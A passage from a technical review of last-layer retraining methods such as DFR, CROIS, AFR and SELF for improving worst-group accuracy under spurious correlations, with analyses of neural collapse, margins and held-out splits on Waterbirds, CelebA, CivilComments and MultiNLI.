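| Dataset | Balancing in standard training | Balancing in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Subsetting | Upweighting |
| CivilComments | Upsampling | Subsetting |
| CivilComments | Upweighting | Upsampling |

Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples chosen for retraining may matter in these cases, but the results could also be due to chance. Each of the two stages has four balancing options, including no balancing, which makes 16 combinations per dataset and 48 across the three datasets with unequal classes. With three seeds each, a few combinations could lead by one standard deviation without any real advantage. The winning combinations also have no obvious pattern.

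The choice of balancing method still matters when group labels are available. Zhang reports that DFR on CelebA consistently did better with subsetting than with upsampling or upweighting, whichever method the first stage used. LaBonte and colleagues found a much smaller difference, with 88.1% for a group-balanced subset and 87.0% for group-balanced sampling. They used an ℓ2 penalty in retraining, while Hill and colleagues used none. This could explain the disagreement, because a last layer trained without a penalty can more easily overfit a few repeated examples.

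Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR probably sets an upper limit for retraining methods that don't use group labels. They argue that two other such methods, AFR and SELF, also work by giving minority examples more influence. On this view, holding out data helps mainly by giving the engineer a small set to rebalance.

### The missing comparison with seen data

Hill and colleagues find that retraining the last layer on unseen data brings little or no gain over well-balanced standard training when the groups are equally unbalanced. They never retrain a last layer on seen data, so their results don't show that seen data would work as well.

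LaBonte and colleagues made that comparison, using class balancing throughout. They retrained the last layer either on the whole training set, which they had already used to train the feature extractor, or on a held-out part of it. The held-out row in this table gives the best result from four splits.

| Class-balanced procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
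| Standard training | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 60.2 ± 2.7 | 67.4 ± 2.4 |
| Last layer on seen data | 71.0 ± 2.5 | 66.9 ± 1.4 | 61.9 ± 0.8 | 67.0 ± 1.5 |
| Last layer on held-out data | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 77.9 ± 1.5 | 63.0 ± 1.5 |

Retraining on seen data made almost no difference, with every result within two points of standard training. The old last layer had already trained on the same examples with the same class balancing, so a new layer fitted to the same features should end up close to the old one. DFR on seen data avoids this by changing the group balance, which gives the new layer a different task from the old one.

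Held-out data did better than seen data by about six points on Waterbirds and CelebA and by 16 points on CivilComments, but worse by four points on MultiNLI. The held-out results are the best of four splits, which favours them. With the fixed 95/5 split reported earlier, the lead on Waterbirds shrinks to 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs, while the leads on CelebA and CivilComments grow slightly to about 7 and 19 points.

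A shorter training run doesn't explain the weak result from seen data on CivilComments. Retraining on seen data took two passes through about 269,000 comments, or about 538,000 examples. The paper's usual setting for text, ten passes through a 5% split, would use only about 135,000.

The CivilComments result therefore complicates the weak-baseline explanation. Upsampling may well have damaged the original network, as Hill and colleagues argue, and so given retraining something to repair. But retraining with upsampling repaired almost none of the damage when it used seen comments, and much of it when it used unseen ones. Neither paper tested subsetting the seen comments, which might also have worked because it would have changed the last layer's training data and avoided the repetition.

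## Tests of feature collapse and margin as explanations

Hill and colleagues first had a different explanation for the gains from retraining on a held-out set with the same imbalance as the training set. It combined a known effect in the feature extractor with a known effect in the last layer. They settled on group balance only after rejecting this explanation.

The effect in the extractor is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. If a network keeps training after it classifies every training example correctly, the features of each class tend to contract towards the class mean. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds are on water, so the waterbird mean is close to the mean for waterbirds on water. A last layer that separates the two class means would separate backgrounds as well as birds.

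In the last layer, gradient descent drifts slowly towards the maximum-margin classifier. Hill and colleagues expected held-out features to remain spread out, because the extractor had not trained on those examples. A maximum-margin classifier fitted to them would have to accommodate the minority examples too, and might treat the groups more evenly. Hill and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Chaudhuri and colleagues that the maximum-margin classifier approaches the best possible worst-group accuracy under certain conditions on the data. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Hill and colleagues say that this result concerns subsampled data. A random held-out split isn't subsampled, so the theory supported the hypothesis only loosely.

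Complete collapse would also make seen data nearly useless for retraining. Every seen waterbird would have the same features whatever its background, so balancing the groups could do little more than move the decision threshold. But on Waterbirds and CelebA, DFR on seen data recovers most of the gain that it achieves with held-out data, which is evidence against complete collapse in those networks.

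### Collapse on training and test data

The premise that held-out features don't collapse comes from *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the features collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. It would be too much to expect every test image to collapse onto the right class mean, because even a network trained on ten examples would then have to place every new image correctly.

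Hui and colleagues also found that larger training sets led to weaker collapse on the training data and stronger collapse on the test data. Collapse isn't universal even on training data, since the features of VGG networks, an older image architecture, kept a noticeable spread on two datasets. In other experiments, features that collapsed more on the training data were less useful for a new task, a problem that a held-out set can't fix.

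The difficulty of the task matters too. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that in the 2020 experiments, the ratio of variance within classes to variance between them was about 0.0001 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a three-layer network's features almost always collapse if it trains for long enough.

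### Measuring collapse with NC1

Hill and colleagues measured collapse with a quantity called NC1. Let hᵢ be the features of example i, m the number of examples, C the number of classes, μ_y the mean of class y and μ_G the average of the class means. The within-class covariance Σ_A and the between-class covariance Σ_R are

Σ_A = (1/m) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ_yᵢ)(hᵢ − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ

Σ_R = (1/C) Σ_y (μ_y − μ_G)(μ_y − μ_G)ᵀ

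and the measure is

NC1 = (1/C) tr(Σ_A Σ_R⁺).

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ_R⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_R. It inverts Σ_R along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. NC1 approaches zero as the examples of each class converge to their class mean.

With two classes, the formula simplifies to NC1 = 2v/D², where D is the distance between the class means and v is the within-class variance along the line joining them. Within-class variance in any other direction does not affect NC1.

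Storing both covariance matrices for Waterbirds would take about 150 GiB, because Hill and colleagues use 100,352 numbers per image and each matrix has that many rows and columns. They avoid this by estimating the trace with random vectors. If the entries of a vector z are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then zᵀMz equals tr(M) on average for any square matrix M. The algorithm draws z, solves Σ_R x = z for x, computes Σ_A x and takes its inner product with z. It can do this by summing vectors over the examples, so it needs only about 2.3 MiB. Averaging over several draws of z makes the estimate more accurate.

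Hill and colleagues used ten draws for the image datasets and three for the text datasets. They argue that few draws are enough because the relative error shrinks as the number of features grows. That holds only if the matrix has many sizeable eigenvalues, but with two classes Σ_A Σ_R⁺ has at most one nonzero eigenvalue. For K normally distributed draws, their variance formula then gives a relative error of at least √(2/K), or 45% on Waterbirds and CelebA and 82% on CivilComments. Averaging over three training runs reduces these figures by about two fifths. Noise of this size would hardly hide a fall of several orders of magnitude, but it could hide a moderate one. With two classes, one could instead compute NC1 exactly, without using more memory, by projecting each example onto the line between the class means.

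Another doubt is that Hill and colleagues seem to have measured NC1 on features from an earlier step than the ones the last layer receives. A ResNet-50 averages its features over a 7 × 7 grid of positions in the image, then passes only 2,048 features to its last layer. Their count of 100,352 is 49 times as many, which matches the number before averaging. Their feature counts for the text models fit the same pattern, with 768 numbers for each position in the text. Features at separate positions vary with where the bird is in the picture, but averaging removes much of that variation. The features that the last layer receives may have collapsed more or less than the measured ones. The exact matrices for 2,048 features would take only 64 MiB.

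### Results for collapse

NC1 fell in the first few epochs on all four datasets and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. At the end of training, its values on the training and held-out sets differed by no more than a factor of ten. Hill and colleagues repeated the image experiments with Swin-Tiny, the transformer from their group-ratio experiments, and got similar results. They conclude that neural collapse is unlikely to influence the original classifier much in these benchmarks.

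The workshop version's results are less uniform. For that version, Hill and colleagues used smaller networks (ResNet-18 and BERT-Tiny) and did not use the random-vector estimate. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, the features had only partly collapsed after the usual amount of training, and NC1 was at least ten times larger on the held-out set than on the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, NC1 was similar on the two sets.

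The difference between the versions could come from the networks or from how NC1 was computed, since both changed. Dataset size doesn't explain which datasets showed collapse, because Waterbirds is the smallest of the four and MultiNLI is one of the largest. The later result puts the NC1 values of training and held-out features within a factor of ten of each other, so held-out features could still have five times the NC1 of training features.

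### Results for margin

To test the second half of the hypothesis, Hill and colleagues retrained last layers on held-out data without a penalty and compared their weights w with the weights w* of a maximum-margin classifier fitted to the same features. They measured the distance between the two directions:

‖ w/‖w‖ − w*/‖w*‖ ‖

This is 0 if the directions agree and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layers had not converged to the maximum-margin direction on Waterbirds, CelebA or CivilComments. Swin-Tiny was also slow to converge.

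These runs took ten times as many steps as the paper's other retraining experiments, but at a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01, so they amount to roughly one ordinary run. The result still shows that retraining normally stops well short of the maximum-margin solution. Soudry and colleagues proved that convergence to that solution is logarithmically slow, so a run ten times longer would probably not have changed much.

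The comparison is clearest on Waterbirds, where the held-out fifth has about 959 images with 2,048 features each, so the classes are almost certainly separable. On CivilComments, half of the validation set has about 22,600 comments with only 768 features each, so the classes may overlap. If they do, no classifier gives every example a positive margin, and gradient descent has a more complicated limit.

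Hill and colleagues then tested whether margins predict accuracy. For each group, they took the smallest margin among its correctly classified held-out examples and correlated it with the group's test accuracy. In the workshop version, they did the same with the average margin, which includes misclassified examples. The table gives the range of correlation coefficients over the groups in each dataset.

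| Dataset | Minimum margin, ResNet-50 or BERT-Base | Minimum margin, ResNet-18 or BERT-Tiny | Average margin, ResNet-18 or BERT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 | −0.03 to 0.38 | −0.42 to 0.66 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 | 0.25 to 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| CivilComments | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.11 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.73 | 0.82 to 0.93 |

With Swin-Tiny, the coefficients for the minimum margin were 0.16 to 0.23 on Waterbirds and 0.30 to 0.47 on CelebA. The minimum margin therefore predicts a group's accuracy poorly, especially on CivilComments.

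Part of the reason may be how Hill and colleagues define the margin. They leave out misclassified examples, so a group's minimum margin stays positive however many of its examples the network gets wrong. They also don't divide the margin by the length of the weight vector, so scaling up the weights raises the margin without changing any predictions. The coefficients also come from only three random seeds. If each coefficient is computed from one pair of numbers per seed, even a coefficient of 0.9 could easily be due to chance.

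The average margin does better on MultiNLI and for the two minority groups of Waterbirds, with coefficients of 0.59 and 0.66. This is somewhat expected, because every misclassified example lowers the average, so a high average margin partly reflects that the network classifies most of the group correctly.

### Why NC1 can miss a shift in one group

These results are evidence against the hypothesis that Hill and colleagues tested. They are much weaker evidence against the memorisation account, because NC1 averages over all examples and the majority groups dominate it. In that account, training changes the features of a few minority examples and leaves most of the class unchanged.

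A hypothetical case shows how little a minority group can contribute to NC1. Suppose training moves the 56 seen waterbirds on land to the mean of the waterbirds on water, while new waterbirds on land stay at the landbird mean. The last layer would then classify almost every seen image in the group correctly and almost every new one incorrectly. If all other images have the same distribution in the seen and unseen data, and the groups have the same proportions in both, an NC1 of 1 on the seen data would become about 1.13 on the unseen data, and an NC1 of 0.1 would become about 0.14.

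Differences of this size are far below a factor of ten and smaller than the minimum error of a single ten-draw estimate. The shift in this example is also along the line between the class means, where NC1 is most sensitive. A shift at right angles to that line would affect NC1 even less, although a retrained last layer might still rely on the features involved.

The margin results are similarly limited. Convergence is so slow that ordinary retraining ends before reaching the maximum-margin solution. But these experiments didn't retrain the last layer on data the network had already seen, and a layer retrained that way could still use a memorised feature well before reaching that solution.

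### Measuring collapse by group

A more sensitive test would measure the spread of each group separately, on seen and unseen examples. Mouheb, Elbatel and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification*, came close to this with mislabelled medical images. They defined the spread of group a as

S_a = (1/n_a) Σ ‖hᵢ − μ_yᵢ‖, summed over the n_a examples in the group.

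The total spread can reach zero only if every S_a does, however small the group. A small but nonzero total is weaker evidence, because a small group might still be far from its class mean.

Mouheb and colleagues split the patients in datasets of eye photographs, skin images and chest X-rays into two groups by sex, age or race. In one group, they relabelled a random 25% of the diseased examples as healthy in the training and validation sets, but kept the test labels correct. They trained for 200 epochs and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. A network can fit the false labels only by memorising them, much as a network that relies on the background can fit a waterbird on land only by memorising it.

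Early in training, the false labels made little difference to test performance in most experiments. By the end, NC1 on the training data was close to zero with or without the false labels, so the networks had memorised the mislabelled examples too. On test data, NC1 was higher for every group with the false labels. Test performance fell for the mislabelled group in all six experiments and for the other group in four. Memorising examples from one group can therefore disturb the features of new examples from both.

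In some experiments, features near collapse also carried less information about the patient's group. Late in training, a linear classifier recovered race less accurately from the features of chest X-rays, though it still recovered sex well. Such a loss would leave group-balanced retraining with less information to use. However, false labels are a more severe problem than a spurious feature, because the core feature itself is paired with the wrong label. The study also reports NC1 by group only for test data, so it doesn't compare how far each group collapsed in training.

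*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) provides related evidence, though it doesn't measure collapse by group. It uses a fully trained network's sensitivity to perturbations to identify training examples that don't fit the spurious correlation. Rebalancing the training data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were available. Minority examples in the training set therefore still differ measurably from majority examples at the end of training, even though the network by then classifies most of them correctly.

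Class-level analysis of margins also appears to be too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives, in a simplified model, whether the growth of each example's margin speeds up or slows down. Growth always slows for majority examples. For a minority example, it can speed up if the spurious feature contributes more than the core feature. Otherwise, it slows less than for a majority example with the same feature strengths. Margin growth can therefore speed up for one example and slow down for another in the same minority group.

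*Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) found that word representations were more collapsed in debiased language models, particularly for words related to fairness, and that encouraging collapse during training improved fairness further. Collapse is therefore not always a sign of bias. A group-by-group measurement on Waterbirds would have to compare seen with unseen examples of the same group, because strong collapse on the seen examples alone wouldn't show that the last layer needs held-out data.

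## Taking a held-out split from the training set

An engineer with no spare data can train the feature extractor on part of the training set and retrain the last layer on the rest, which the extractor hasn't seen. The extractor then trains on fewer examples, and the scarce minority examples have to be split between the two stages.

### CROIS and the size of the split

Nguyen and colleagues' method, CROIS, has one main setting, the retraining fraction, which is the share of the training set used to retrain the last layer. With a retraining fraction of 0.30, the method runs as follows.

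1. Divide the training set at random, with 70% for the extractor and 30% for the last layer. Only the 30% need group labels.
2. Train the whole network on the 70% by standard training. Keep the version with the highest average accuracy on the validation set.
3. Freeze the extractor and fine-tune the last layer on the 30% with group DRO, which shifts weight towards whichever group has the highest loss.
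4. Keep the last layer with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

Group labels for the other 70% would not have helped on Waterbirds. When Nguyen and colleagues used them to train the extractor with group DRO or example reweighting, the final worst-group accuracy was 88.6% or 88.8%, compared with 90.2% after standard training.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for four retraining fractions and, for comparison, for group DRO, which trains the whole network on the whole labelled training set.

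| Retraining fraction | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | not possible | 88.9 ± 1.1 | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 63.3 ± 7.8 |
| 0.10 | 83.5 ± 3.2 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 75.3 ± 2.1 | 68.7 ± 1.7 |
| 0.30 | 89.6 ± 1.2 | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 77.9 ± 0.2 | 68.6 ± 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 89.5 ± 0.6 | 88.2 ± 2.1 | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 71.0 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO, whole network | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 ± 2.1 |

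The number of minority examples explains much of the difference between the two image datasets. A tenth of the Waterbirds training set contains about six waterbirds on land. A twentieth of the CelebA training set contains about 69 blond men, more than the number of waterbirds on land in the full Waterbirds set.

On CivilComments, a 0.05 split gives an average no better than standard training (63.2%), and the runs vary by almost eight points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the severe group imbalance. But the smallest group should still have about 52 comments in that split, close to the 69 blond men that were enough on CelebA. Another possible cause is that they retrained with groups based on a single identity, so the retraining did nothing to protect most of the 16 groups that determine the score.

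They suggest choosing the split less randomly, for instance by filtering on the class label first so that the split contains more minority examples. In an extreme version of this idea, Kirichenko and colleagues trained extractors without the minority groups.

### Better features or more minority examples

A larger split gives the last layer more minority examples but leaves the feature extractor less training data. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy peaks at a split fraction of 0.30 and then drops by 3.5 points, which is more than the variation between runs. Accuracy on CelebA also drops at 0.50, but only by about one standard deviation.

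Average accuracy does not reliably show whether the features have become worse. On Waterbirds, it fell from 95.4% to 90.8% as the retraining fraction rose from 0.10 to 0.30, while worst-group accuracy rose by six points. The same pattern would appear if the features were equally good and the last layer had stopped relying on the background. On CelebA, average accuracy was 91.9% at retraining fractions of both 0.05 and 0.50, so it shows no sign of damage from halving the extractor's data.

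A more direct test suggests that the Waterbirds extractor needs little training. Nguyen and colleagues stopped training the extractor at different points and retrained the last layer each time on the same 30%. After one epoch, the original network's worst-group accuracy was close to zero on the validation set, but with a retrained last layer it was 85.2% on the test set. Retraining gave 89.5% after 20 epochs and 87.7% after 250. The extractor started from ImageNet weights, so it probably already had most of the necessary features. Holding out 30% of the data might do more harm to a network that starts from random weights.

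The low score on Waterbirds with a 0.10 split is also partly due to the ℓ2 penalty. Retraining reached 83.5% with the default penalty of 0.0001, but between 85.8% and 86.4% with three other penalties (including none). With a 0.30 split, all four penalties gave between 89.1% and 89.8%. Tripling the split therefore adds six points at the default penalty but only three or four at the others.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained the extractor on the full training set and retrained the last layer on a twentieth of the validation set, a sample that included seven waterbirds on land. They tuned the retraining for this small sample, using a much stronger penalty and smaller batches, and reached 87.8%. A handful of minority images can therefore be enough, at least when the extractor is trained on all the training data and the last layer is carefully tuned.

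The number of weights retrained also matters. Retraining the entire network with group DRO on the same 30% split gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.8% on Waterbirds and 78.3% on CelebA, while retraining only the last layer gave 90.2% and 90.4%. Retraining only the last layer was also three points better on MultiNLI, and the two approaches tied on CivilComments.

### What the generalisation bound justifies

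Nguyen and colleagues support their split with a bound on how much worse the last layer can do on new examples than on its own retraining data. Let n_g be the number of retraining examples in group g, X_g the matrix of their features, G the number of groups and B the largest allowed length of the weight vector. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the true loss and the retraining loss is, for every group, at most

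max over g of [ 2B‖X_g‖ / n_g + 3(ln 2 + B) √( ln(2G/δ) / (2n_g) ) ].

If every feature vector has length at most 1, the first term is at most 2B/√n_g. Both terms then shrink in proportion to 1/√n_g, so the smallest group determines the bound, and quadrupling the number of waterbirds on land would halve it.

The theoretical argument assumes that the features used for retraining are independent draws from each group's distribution. Features of data the network has already trained on are not, so to this extent the theory supports using a held-out split.

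The bound doesn't support any particular split size. For Waterbirds at 0.30, the split has 18 waterbirds on land. With B = 1, G = 4 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.4, while a classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of only 0.69. Nguyen and colleagues measured a gap of 0.02. Even B = 1 is too small for their network, since it would keep the logistic loss above 0.31 on every example and they measured 0.27 on the worst test group. A realistic B would make the bound even looser.

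The measured gaps don't follow the bound either. On CelebA, the gap in worst-group loss was 0.038 at a fraction of 0.10, 0.006 at 0.30 and 0.076 at 0.50, although the number of blond men in the split grew with each increase. On Waterbirds, the gaps at the same fractions were 0.206, 0.020 and 0.018, which is closer to what the bound predicts.

To account for the extractor, the paper adds a standard bound for deep networks and observes that the average loss can't exceed the worst-group loss. This is true of any single classifier, but the first-stage network and the retrained one have different last layers, so the average loss of the first-stage network doesn't bound the worst-group loss of the retrained one. The paper concedes that such bounds are "most likely not informative" and only suggest how to design an algorithm.

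### Automatic feature reweighting

CROIS needs group labels for every example in the split. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace them with the network's own mistakes. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains the network on 80% of the training set and computes, for each example in the other 20%, the probability pᵢ that the network gives to the right label. A network that relies on the background gives unseen waterbirds on land a low pᵢ. AFR then retrains the last layer with the weights

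μᵢ = β(yᵢ) exp(−γ pᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) exp(−γ pⱼ),

where β(y) is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples with label y, and γ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples. The full objective is

Σ μᵢ loss(W h(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ‖(W, b) − (W₀, b₀)‖²,

where W₀ and b₀ are the original last layer. The second term stops the new layer from moving too far from the old one to suit a few examples.

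With γ = 4, a landbird on land with p = 0.95 has an exponential factor of e^(−3.8) = 0.022. A waterbird on land with p = 0.30 has a factor of e^(−1.2) = 0.301, so it gets about 13.5 times as much weight. Landbirds are 3.3 times as common as waterbirds, so the class correction raises this ratio to about 45. At γ = 0, only the class correction remains, and AFR becomes class-balanced retraining.

On Waterbirds, a γ of 4.4 gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight, while their shares of the training set ranged from 1% to 73%. The next table gives worst-group accuracy. Chest X-rays is a pneumonia dataset with images from two sources, and the source is the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues took most of the figures for the other methods from earlier papers.

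| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 4.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 52.3 |
| AFR | 90.4 ± 1.1 | 82.0 ± 0.5 | 73.4 ± 0.6 | 68.7 ± 0.6 | 56.0 ± 3.4 |
| DFR on validation data | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 74.7 ± 0.7 | 70.1 ± 0.8 | 59.8 ± 1.8 |

AFR comes within four points of DFR on every dataset but CelebA, without group labels for the examples it trains on. It falls short on CelebA because it weights examples by the network's predictions. Blond women are the second-worst group there and outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1, so a γ large enough to favour blond men gives far more total weight to blond women. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to compute balanced weights from the predictions and class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups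 either. With group-balanced weights on the same held-out photographs, the last layer reached up to 86% worst-group accuracy.

The size of the split had little effect on AFR's worst-group accuracy. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the training set held out, it was 89.0%, 90.4%, 89.8% and 88.8% on Waterbirds, and between 80.9% and 84.2% on CelebA.

AFR would fail if the split contained no minority examples. Qiu and colleagues consider this very unlikely. In their example, the training set has 10,000 examples and a 5% minority, so a split of one fifth would contain 100 minority examples on average. They put the standard deviation at around 30, but it is closer to 10, which makes a split with no minority examples even less likely than they suggest. The margin is smaller on Waterbirds, where the split would contain only 11 waterbirds on land on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.

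### Selective last-layer finetuning

LaBonte and colleagues select examples instead of weighting them. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), gives every held-out example a score, keeps the n examples with the highest scores and fine-tunes the old last layer on them with class balancing. They tried four scores:

- the final network's loss on the example (misclassification);
- the loss of an early-stopped version of the network, saved partway through training;
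- the disagreement between the final network's predictions with and without dropout in the last layer;
- the disagreement between the final and the early-stopped network.

Disagreement doesn't depend on the correct label, so the engineer needs labels only for the n selected examples, at most 500 in these experiments. The held-out data came from half of the validation set, so the extractor lost no training data. The same procedure could run on a split of the training set, but the extractor would then have less data to train on.

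A simplified model shows why disagreement should pick out minority examples. Suppose both networks compute the same features but weight them differently, with the core and spurious weights adding up to the same total in each. If one network puts δ more weight on the spurious feature, it puts δ less on the core feature, so their scores differ by δ(s − c), where c and s are the values of the core and spurious features. In a majority example, c and s have the same sign and partly cancel, so with c = 1 and s = 2 the scores differ by δ. In a minority example, c and s have opposite signs, so with c = 1 and s = −2 the scores differ by 3δ. The gap is larger on minority examples whichever network relies more on the spurious feature. This is useful on CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early-stopped network did better.

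Their worst-group accuracies were as follows.

| Examples used for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out data, class-balanced | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |
| Random selection | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 |
| Misclassified by final network | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 62.7 ± 4.6 | 72.2 ± 2.2 |
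| Misclassified by early-stopped network | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 80.4 ± 3.9 | 65.8 ± 7.6 | 73.3 ± 1.2 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3 ± 0.5 | 85.7 ± 1.6 | 69.9 ± 5.2 | 68.7 ± 3.4 |
| Disagreement with early-stopped network | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |

Random selection does surprisingly well. On CelebA it beats class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set by more than six points, though its results vary widely. The choice of points can't explain that gain, since it is random. The gain could come from fine-tuning the old layer gently on a small set, or from tuning n and the learning rate on group-labelled data, which the full-set version did not use. Non-random selection clearly beats random selection only on MultiNLI.

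The share of minority examples in the selected set also does not track accuracy closely. On CelebA, blond men made up 25% of the examples selected by misclassification and only 2% of those selected by disagreement with the early-stopped network, yet the two methods' accuracies are within a point of each other. On CivilComments, misclassification raised the worst group's share from 7% to 51%, but accuracy was far lower than with random selection. These results do not fit well with Hill and colleagues' view that SELF works by implicit group balancing. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that misclassification picks the noisiest examples. That would fit with the fine-tuned layer still getting more than 99% of the selected comments wrong, but it also got nearly all the selected MultiNLI pairs wrong, and misclassification worked best there.

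### The same signals on seen data

AFR and the misclassification version of SELF both depend on the network making mistakes on minority examples. Once a network has memorised those examples, p is close to 1 for all of them and the mistakes disappear. Nguyen and colleagues trained a Waterbirds network on 70% of the data, and it made no errors on those images. On the held-out split, before retraining, it misclassified 10 of the 18 waterbirds on land and 10 of the 43 landbirds on water. These two minority groups make up 4% of the held-out split but nearly 40% of the errors on it.

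If p is close to 1 for every seen example, the exponential factors in AFR are nearly equal and only the class correction is left. AFR would then be nearly the same as class-balanced retraining on seen data, which changed worst-group accuracy by less than two points in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments. A very large γ could magnify the remaining differences. At γ = 10,000, an example with p = 0.999 gets about 8,000 times the weight of one with p = 0.9999. But nearly all the weight would then go to a few examples, which needn't come from the minority groups.

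CelebA is different because the network misclassified 54% of the blond men even in its training photographs, compared with 65% in unseen ones. Blond men make up about 13% of the errors in both sets, so selecting misclassified photographs would have found them just as well in the training set. The shift in the training photographs' features could still harm a last layer retrained on them.

Early stopping can also avoid the problem. Just Train Twice, an older method that AFR and SELF build on, stops training a first network before it memorises the training set, then trains a second network with extra weight on the training examples the first one got wrong. If the first network trains for too long, it makes no errors on the training set, and the method has nothing to reweight. The two SELF scores that use an early-stopped network could also work on examples the networks were trained on. For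 instance, the early-stopped and final networks should disagree strongly on a waterbird on land that the final network has memorised.

Neither paper tests its signal on data the network has already seen. Qiu and colleagues computed their weights only on held-out examples, and LaBonte and colleagues retrained on seen data with class balancing but without SELF's selection.

### Learning the weights from a labelled target set

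A more recent method uses a small group-labelled set to decide how much each held-out example should count. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, divide the data three ways. One part without group labels trains the extractor, a second part without group labels trains the last layer, and a group-labelled target set guides the weights ωᵢ on the second part. The problem has two levels:

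minimise over ω the maximum over groups g of L_g(θ(ω)),
where θ(ω) minimises Σ ωᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

Here θ is the last layer, ℓᵢ is its loss on held-out example i, and L_g is its average loss on group g of the target set. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

To improve the weights, the method has to predict how the last layer would change if one example counted slightly more. Raising ωᵢ by a small ε adds ε∇ℓᵢ to the gradient, which was zero at the minimum. The minimum therefore moves by about −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss. The loss of group g changes in proportion to

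Iᵢ = −∇L_gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

which statisticians call the influence of example i. If Iᵢ is negative, giving the example more weight lowers the group's loss. The method adjusts the weights accordingly, refits the last layer and repeats, and it combines the groups much as group DRO does.

Doing this for a whole network would be impractical, because H would have a row and a column for every weight in the network. An earlier method, MAPLE, leaves H out and compares only the two gradients, but Qiao and colleagues criticise this as imprecise. Restricting the problem to the last layer makes H small enough to use, and an ℓ2 penalty on that layer guarantees a single minimum. The penalty also keeps example weights from losing their effect, as they tend to in networks that fit all their training data.

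Unseen data also matter here because giving extra weight to a memorised example in the second part would mostly strengthen its memorised feature, which does not help on the target set. The example's influence would be close to zero even if it came from the right group.

Qiao and colleagues report an average gain of 1.0 percentage point in worst-group accuracy over the best earlier method with the same number of group labels. This gain is no larger than the run-to-run variation in many of the results above.

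### Group labels for tuning

All of these methods still use some group labels. CROIS on a Waterbirds training split needs them for the 1,439 images in the split and the 1,199 validation images used to select the final layer, more than twice as many as DFR needs on the validation set. AFR needs none for retraining but uses the validation set's group labels to choose γ, λ and when to stop. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues searched 165 combinations of 33 γ values and five λ values. SELF uses group labels to choose n, the learning rate and the early-stopped checkpoint or dropout rate. Qiao and colleagues' target set is an additional use of group labels, because they reserve a separate validation set for tuning.

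AFR's results depend considerably on tuning. With λ = 0 and a fixed 100 steps, it reached 81.1% on CelebA at γ = 2 but only 61.0% at γ = 8. On Waterbirds, γ = 2 gave 76.2% and γ = 4 gave 84.4%. Almost every setting beat standard training, but no single value of γ was good on both datasets.

The tuning set can be small. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues got nearly all of AFR's improvement with group labels for just five validation images, while DFR fitted to such a small set did worse than standard training. LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF still worked well with 1% of the labels, which is six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. Five images can hardly distinguish the 165 combinations in AFR's search range, so the AFR result mostly means that all of them worked. The search range for γ also differed by dataset (4 to 20 on Waterbirds, 1 to 3 on CelebA, and 100 to 100,000 on MultiNLI),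 so someone with a new dataset and five labelled images wouldn't know where to search.

### Cross-fitting

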